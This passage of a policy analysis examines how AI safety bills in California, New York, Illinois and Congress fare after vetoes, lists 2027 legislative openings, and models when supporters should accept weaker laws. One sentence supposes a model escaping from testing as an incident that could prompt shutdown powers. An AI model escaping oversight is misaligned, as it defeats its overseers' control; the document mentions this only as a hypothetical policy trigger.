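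The Teamsters and the California Medical Association, two groups outside the AI industry, both revived bills that Governor Newsom had vetoed. According to CalMatters, the Teamsters have given California legislators at least $2.7 million since 2015, and the medical association has given at least $3.5 million. The doctors' bill restricts private equity firms that invest in medical practices. The new version dropped a power that Newsom had thought unnecessary, which would have let the attorney general block sales, and he signed it in October 2025. The Teamsters' bill stalled. Money probably helped both groups get a second hearing, but only the doctors had removed the governor's objection.

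### Why the table cannot give a probability

Whether a bill met the objection can be judged in nine cases, six that later passed and three that did not. Two of the nine bills did not meet the objection, and both failed. If meeting the objection made no difference, there would be about an 8% chance (3/9 × 2/8) that both would be among the three failures.

Because the table tests eight predictors, one of them could easily look this good even if none matters. If each had a 1 in 12 (about 8%) chance of doing so by luck, and they were independent, the chance that at least one would is 1 − (11/12)^8, or about 50%.

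The result also depends on individual judgements. SB 53 scores "partly" because it followed the advice of Newsom's experts but kept the computing threshold he had criticised. If it scored "no" instead, the 8% would rise to about 23%.

The cases are not independent either. Three of the successes depended on Newsom's decision, and SB 53 later served as a model for New York and Illinois. If he had vetoed SB 53 as well, those two states might have had no law to copy, and there could have been three fewer successes. The fourteen cases therefore provide much less information than fourteen unrelated bills would.

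Meeting the objection to a failed bill plausibly helps a later version pass, because a governor who rejects a bill over one provision has less reason to reject a version without it. This makes the link between meeting objections and later passage more believable than the numbers alone would, but a sponsor still can't tell from it whether meeting an objection raises the chance of passage by five percentage points or by fifty.

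### The bills that nobody remembers

The table mostly contains well-known bills, and bills often become well known because they reach a governor or become law. Many others failed with little attention. The labour committee's analysis lists several workplace AI bills that the legislature's appropriations committees stopped in 2026 alone. One of them, AB 1898, would have required employers to tell workers when an AI tool helped to make decisions about them. McNerney had given up a similar requirement to get SB 947 signed.

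Bauer-Kahan has also been trying since 2023 to pass a bill against discrimination by automated systems. An appropriations committee stopped the first version, AB 331. The second, AB 2930, died on the Senate's inactive file in 2024, and the third, AB 1018, was on the same file in June 2026. The bill has come back twice without a veto, a governor's message or much publicity. Including more such bills would add many failures to the table.

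It would also weaken the table's best predictor, whether a bill met the objection raised against it, because committees that hold a bill rarely explain why. AB 2930, for example, can't be scored on this because no one published the objection. The advice to answer the objection therefore applies mainly to bills that have already passed both chambers, which are a small and unusually successful group.

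Even a bill on the inactive file can still become law. AB 1331, on workplace surveillance, was there in June 2026, and Newsom signed it three months later. A study that ended in June would have counted it as a failure.

### When is a weaker law a success?

The table counts any successor that became law, even if it kept almost nothing from the original bill, so meeting the governor's objection is a partly circular predictor of passage. If a governor objects to a bill's main duty, the easiest way to meet the objection is to remove that duty. That makes the bill more likely to pass, but it may no longer do what the sponsor wanted.

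A stricter test is to identify the main duty from what the sponsor said when introducing the first bill, then check whether the bill that passed kept it. The main duty has to be identified before the bills are compared, because a sponsor whose later bill passed has an incentive to say that the parts it kept were the ones that mattered.

SB 947 easily meets this test. McNerney's central aim was to stop employers from leaving dismissals to software, and the new law does that more firmly than SB 7 would have. The EU's rules for general-purpose models also meet it, since the main dispute was whether they would be binding, and they are. The Illinois bill meets it if the audit was the central aim.

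The RAISE Act lost its main duty if that duty was the ban on releasing unsafe models, which Hochul had legislators remove. SB 53 also lacks such a ban, but it keeps its purpose if the aim was to make companies write down and follow safety plans. SB 1119 is hard to classify. Companies may now offer children a chatbot that AB 1064 would have banned, but they must take measures against the same harmful behaviour, and families can sue if they do not.

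## How can supporters and opponents prepare for the next opening?

Both sides should plan first for openings with known dates, because 2027 has more than a dozen of them and openings created by incidents can't be scheduled. Between openings, they can draft text, recruit allies and learn what each veto player will accept. There is fair historical evidence that this work affects a law's content, but much weaker evidence that it makes a law more likely to pass.

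### Openings with dates

Michael Howlett's study of Canadian politics, cited in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018), suggests that elections open policy windows more often than anything else. Planning for an election may therefore make more sense than planning for a random event.

California has the most promising opening of early 2027. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". Gavin Newsom said on 1 December that four legislators had drafted bills based on his administration's November recommendations (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*). He did not name the legislators, but Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and compulsory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker has proposed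 a bill on the pace of AI development. Newsom also planned an executive order telling state agencies to prepare for the new laws before they pass.

Newsom would prefer a special session because laws passed in one can take effect sooner, but Becerra would probably have to call it. Otherwise the bills will follow the ordinary calendar, and Becerra may not have to decide on them until October.

In the list below, "about" marks a date that follows the pattern of recent years.

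| Date | What happens | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| 7 December 2026 | California's new legislature meets | Members can introduce the drafted bills |
| 31 December 2026 | Six AI companies' deadline for hiring outside auditors | A missed deadline would help supporters of a law |
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | The new oversight office can start to use its powers |
| 1 January | California's first yearly review of SB 53's definitions is due | Either side can cite it when asking for amendments |
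| 3 January | The new Congress begins | Sponsors must reintroduce every federal bill |
| 4 January | Becerra takes office | He can call a special session |
| 31 January | Minimum standards are due under the White House accord | They may become the starting point for a federal bill |
| About 20 February | California's deadline for introducing bills | Later ideas need an existing bill to carry them |
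| 31 May | Illinois's regular session ends | Legislators have few easy chances after this to change the audit duty before it begins |
| About early June | New York's session ends | The governor can then negotiate changes until December |
| Summer | Congressional committees write the defence bill | It could carry safety duties or preemption |
| 2 August | EU duties reach general-purpose models released before August 2025 | Developers of older models must comply |
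| About mid-September | California's legislature finishes for the year | The governor has about a month to sign or veto |
| 30 September | The federal budget year ends | Spending bills could fund AI testing or limit state laws |
| 2 December | The EU's delayed duties for high-risk uses begin | Companies may ask for another delay |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's audits begin | Other states can start to see how they work |

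By the date of the final decision, it is often too late to change a bill. SB 53 lost its audit requirement in the Assembly Appropriations Committee in late August 2025, a month before Newsom signed it. Anyone who wants audits in a 2027 California bill should plan for that committee as well as the governor.

### Openings without dates

An incident or a sudden advance in AI capability can create an opening for legislation at any time, but many alarming events lead to no new law. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post that favours halting the development of more capable AI, lists what an incident needs to produce an effective response. It has to happen early enough, and it should be vivid, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI and want to restrain it, and advocates must have a well-formed policy ready.

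According to the post, few incidents are likely to pass. After a pandemic, investigators might never establish whether AI had helped someone design the pathogen. After a cyberattack, governments might buy more AI for defence. These grades come from people who want a particular response, so they are more useful as a list of ways an incident can fail than as a forecast.

In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) calls it a fantasy that a smaller disaster will bring easy support. In 1988, for example, a graduate student released a program that compromised 5–10% of internet-connected computers within a day. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the government prosecuted him under an existing law, but the weaknesses in the network remained.

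The legislative calendar also affects how soon legislators can respond to an incident. If one happens in June, California's legislators can amend a bill that is already moving, but after mid-September they usually have to wait until January. Supporters can prepare by keeping a modest bill on the same subject pending, so that legislators have something to amend. SB 53 gained its main duties six months after its introduction, and Illinois legislators put their audit law into an existing bill, so opponents have reason to watch even small bills.

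Different incidents also call for different laws. The theft of a model would support security rules, while a model's escape from testing would support incident reports and shutdown powers. If models became much better at designing their successors, legislators might want the power to cap such work, which the Governor of California included among the November recommendations. A group that has drafted only one bill may find that the public wants a different problem solved.

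### The work between openings

Cairney's three habits are telling a persuasive story about a problem, having a feasible solution ready before politicians pay attention, and adapting to the particular policy window. The second habit comes directly from Kingdon's account of these windows.

**A sponsor could keep drafts of the bill at several strengths.** The strong draft would have state safety standards, audits and a shutdown power, the middle one audits like those in Illinois, and the light one published frameworks and broader incident reports. The sponsor should also decide in advance which provisions to trade first, because negotiators often have only days at the end of a session and can easily accept a small wording change that severely weakens a duty. This happened to SB 53's rule on reporting stolen model weights.

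A record of objections should include what each veto player said, when they said it, and what they later signed. A sponsor who had read only Newsom's veto message on SB 1047 might have spent a year redesigning a computing threshold that Newsom later signed unchanged. Becerra's statements are encouraging, but he has not yet had to sign or veto a frontier bill, so his statements should carry less weight than a record of decisions would.

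**Both sides can gather evidence from people the veto player trusts.** Newsom's September 2026 executive order led to an 85-page report in two months. The four outside advisers included Gillian Hadfield, a specialist in AI regulation who had also reviewed the draft of California's 2025 expert report. The state could work this quickly partly because it had earlier work to build on.

More evidence will not always change how people see a problem. In Cairney's example of tobacco control, campaigners had strong evidence that smoking caused disease, but they also talked about harm to children, calculated the economic cost and argued for a right to clean air. A report on the capabilities of frontier AI models may do little to persuade a governor whose main worry is that companies will leave the state. A study of compliance costs would address that worry more directly.

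One way to prepare is to find a sponsor who will try again. McNerney brought back his workplace bill after a veto and is now returning to frontier AI. Legislators also retire, lose elections and move to other offices, so a bill is safer with a second author who understands it. The blogger gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, recommends building relationships with legislative staff as well, because they draft much of the text and legislators often trust them more than they trust outside experts.

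**Unusual allies.** A safety bill needs Republican support to pass Congress. *Shift resources to advocacy now* advises finding Republicans who will publicly endorse a proposal before it becomes law. It also says that the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, had a strategy of having legislation ready, talking to people about it and preparing for a crisis. New allies usually want something in return, and a bill that includes all their requests may attract new opponents.

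Advocates can also change venue or borrow a solution that specialists elsewhere have already criticised and improved. Cairney thinks one determined person can achieve more in a small government than in Washington, which is encouraging for people working in the states. But he warns against expecting to change venue often. In the ten years after he studied how campaigners moved Scotland's smoking ban to a more sympathetic parliament, he did not find another example.

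*You, yes you, need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy* (2026) proposes that every AI policy organisation write a detailed plan for the one to three crises it considers most likely, list specific tasks, and update the plan twice a year. Staff would then work backwards from the plan to see what is missing. For example, if the plan is to call a committee's chief of staff on the first day, someone needs to have met that person already.

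### Does preparation work?

The best-known examples come from US crisis laws. As gabsherm recounts, officials had worked on a plan for months before the Treasury's three-page proposal set the terms of the 2008 bank rescue. A federal commission published more than 80 recommendations on cybersecurity nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public in 2020, and Congress drew on them for a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Older surveillance proposals became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

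These cases support a limited claim. The ready text shaped the laws, but the cyber law took more than a year, and in the bank rescue the Treasury soon spent most of the first money on bank shares instead of the bad mortgage assets it had planned to buy. In all three cases, as gabsherm points out, the ideas came through relationships inside government, so they offer little evidence of how well outside campaigners can do the same.

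*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) studied the responses to the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and Covid-19. It concluded that governments respond best when they can use existing institutions and expertise. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain's new cybersecurity centre helped coordinate the response, and the government later strengthened its own system. Few international rules followed, because no international body had the authority or a plan. This evidence concerns governments and treaties more than state bills, and three cases are too few to show how often preparation succeeds.

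A more serious problem with looking for early drafts of successful laws is that it leaves out prepared proposals that failed. If 50 groups have proposals ready when a crisis begins and legislators adopt two, a researcher who studies those two laws will find preparation behind both and miss the other 48. To learn whether preparation helps, we would need to compare how prepared and unprepared proposals did after the same crisis.

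Frank Baumgartner and colleagues avoided part of this problem in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) by following 98 issues in Washington, whether or not they led to a law. Policy stayed the same on most of them, and the side with more money did not win much more often. The study is useful evidence that defenders of the status quo have an advantage, but it did not test drafts or crisis plans. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argued in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011) that single campaigns are poor evidence of skill because their outcomes depend so much on events and opponents. They recommended judging organisations by how well they adapt over many years.

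The only direct evidence that planning helps with AI incidents is a remark in the checklist post that some people found similar planning very helpful when responding to the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident in July 2026. They may have worked faster and with less confusion, but nobody has shown that their planning changed a bill. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that almost no one is preparing in advance, so there may be few cases to study yet. Planning is still sensible because it takes few resources compared with a campaign, and most of the drafts are useful even without an incident.

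### A weak law now or a strong one later?

Preparation also means deciding which offers to refuse. Suppose supporters value a strong law at 8, a weak law at 4 and no law at 0. If they accept the weak law, legislators later strengthen it into one worth 8 with probability *s*. If they hold out, they win the strong law with probability *p* and otherwise get nothing.

Accepting is worth 4 + 4*s* on average, and holding out is worth 8*p*. Supporters should accept when 4 + 4*s* is greater than 8*p*. If *s* is 0.2, accepting is worth 4.8, so they should hold out only if *p* is above 0.6.

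People expect a high *s* if they think a first law builds momentum, and a low one if they think it relieves the pressure for further action.

| Chance that a weak law becomes strong (*s*) | Value of accepting | Hold out only if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 7.2 | 0.9 |

Supporters should usually accept a law that is worth half of what they want. Even if passing it ended all interest in the subject, holding out would make sense only if the strong law had a better than even chance of passing. The starting estimate for a prominent vetoed bill was about a one in three chance of passing in any form during the next session, and the chance of passing at full strength must be lower. A new governor who has promised the stronger duties, as Becerra has, might justify waiting.

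The answer changes if the weak law would displace existing laws. Suppose a weak federal law, still worth 4, would replace state laws worth 3. Supporters who hold out keep the 3 even if they fail, so waiting is worth 3 + 5*p*. With *s* at 0.2, the break-even *p* falls from 0.6 to 0.36. Supporters therefore have good reason to demand much more from a federal bill with preemption than from a state's first law.

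The choice also depends on how much a "weak" law contains. If it were worth only 2, accepting it would be worth 2 + 6*s*, and the break-even *p* would be 0.4 when *s* is 0.2. Holding out is also more attractive if supporters who fail to get the strong law can still get the weak one later.

No one has a good estimate of *s*. Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California had dropped, so a weak law can at least lead to a stronger one in another state. But California has not yet strengthened SB 53, and the 2027 bills will be the first real test of whether it will.

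Tobacco regulation shows why *s* needs a time limit. In 1966 the United States began requiring a single cautious line on cigarette packets, after companies had lobbied against stronger warnings. Bommasani and colleagues add that weaker federal rules displaced stronger state efforts. Congress strengthened the wording in 1970 and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television, but it did not give the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco until 2009, more than four decades after the first warnings. Measuring *s* after five years would capture some momentum but miss this main regulatory power.

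Supporters can try to raise *s* when they negotiate the weak law. A yearly review, incident reports or an office with power to write rules would give later legislators evidence and a reason to revisit the law. In this example, raising *s* by 0.1 is worth 0.4, so supporters could trade a provision worth less than that for a good review clause.

### How opponents can prepare

The same numbers can help opponents decide when to compromise. Suppose opponents lose exactly what supporters gain, and both sides agree that *s* is 0.2. Supporters will then accept the weak law only when *p* is below 0.6, but opponents will want to offer it only when *p* is above 0.6, so no deal would make both sides better off.

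But companies may also value certainty or uniform rules. If that is worth 1 to them, their average loss from the weak law falls from 4.8 to 3.8, and they should prefer that law whenever *p* is above 0.475. Both sides then gain from a deal when *p* is between 0.475 and 0.6. They may also reach a deal because each side is more optimistic than the other about what will happen after the weak law passes.

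Opponents have four main tools:

- A light template gives a reluctant governor something to sign, as SB 53 did in New York. But legislators elsewhere can add to it, as they did in Illinois.
- Voluntary commitments, such as those in the White House accord, can satisfy legislators who want to see some action, but they may also make a later law easier to pass.
- Preemption could close many state openings at once, so it offers opponents the largest gain. It needs a majority in Congress that they have not yet found.
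- Delay gives companies time to prepare and may bring in friendlier officeholders. It also leaves the dispute open for longer. If the chance of a serious incident were 20% a year, a two-year delay would carry a 36% chance of at least one (1 − 0.8²).

Opponents benefit as much as supporters from having their own text ready. A company that objects to an audit can propose a narrower one, with limits on what auditors may copy and a list of people qualified to do the work. If it only says no, others will write those details. Wilkinson and colleagues found that countries with little say in the negotiations after the 2008 crisis had to accept rules that richer economies had written.

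Industry probably starts ahead. Tech Policy Press' *The end of the beginning for AI policy* lists an organised and well-funded opposition among the things that hurt safety advocates during the window that opened in 2022. More than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists work on AI, according to gabsherm. That number overstates the opposition to safety laws, since these lobbyists also work on chips, copyright and government contracts, and some of their employers support regulation.

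### The danger of laws written after a shock

Opponents also have a serious objection to the strategy of waiting for an incident. Frightened legislators may pass a law that targets the wrong problem, gives officials too much power or imposes costs that nobody has examined. Wilkinson and colleagues share part of this concern. They expect a crisis to produce some rules and warn that those rules may be badly designed if nobody has prepared.

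A ready draft reduces the risk of careless drafting, because there has been time to define terms, estimate costs and find loopholes. It offers less protection against excessive power. Much of the PATRIOT Act came from proposals that existed before the September 11 attacks, which made it easier to pass measures that had earlier met resistance. Critics still consider the act a leading example of overreach after a shock.

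An expiry date is one possible safeguard, since legislators would have to look at the law again. Both sides would also know in advance when that debate was due. But Congress put expiry dates on 16 of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance provisions and made 14 of them permanent in 2006, so a second vote does not guarantee that legislators will seriously reconsider a law.

A better protection is to publish drafts early and ask likely opponents to criticise them before an incident. Supporters may dislike this because it gives the other side time to organise, but they would learn which objections they can meet with small concessions. Legislators in a hurry would also have a text that its critics had already examined. California's new bills will probably get more of that scrutiny in ordinary committee hearings than in a special session, so Becerra will have to weigh it against the months a special session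 could save.
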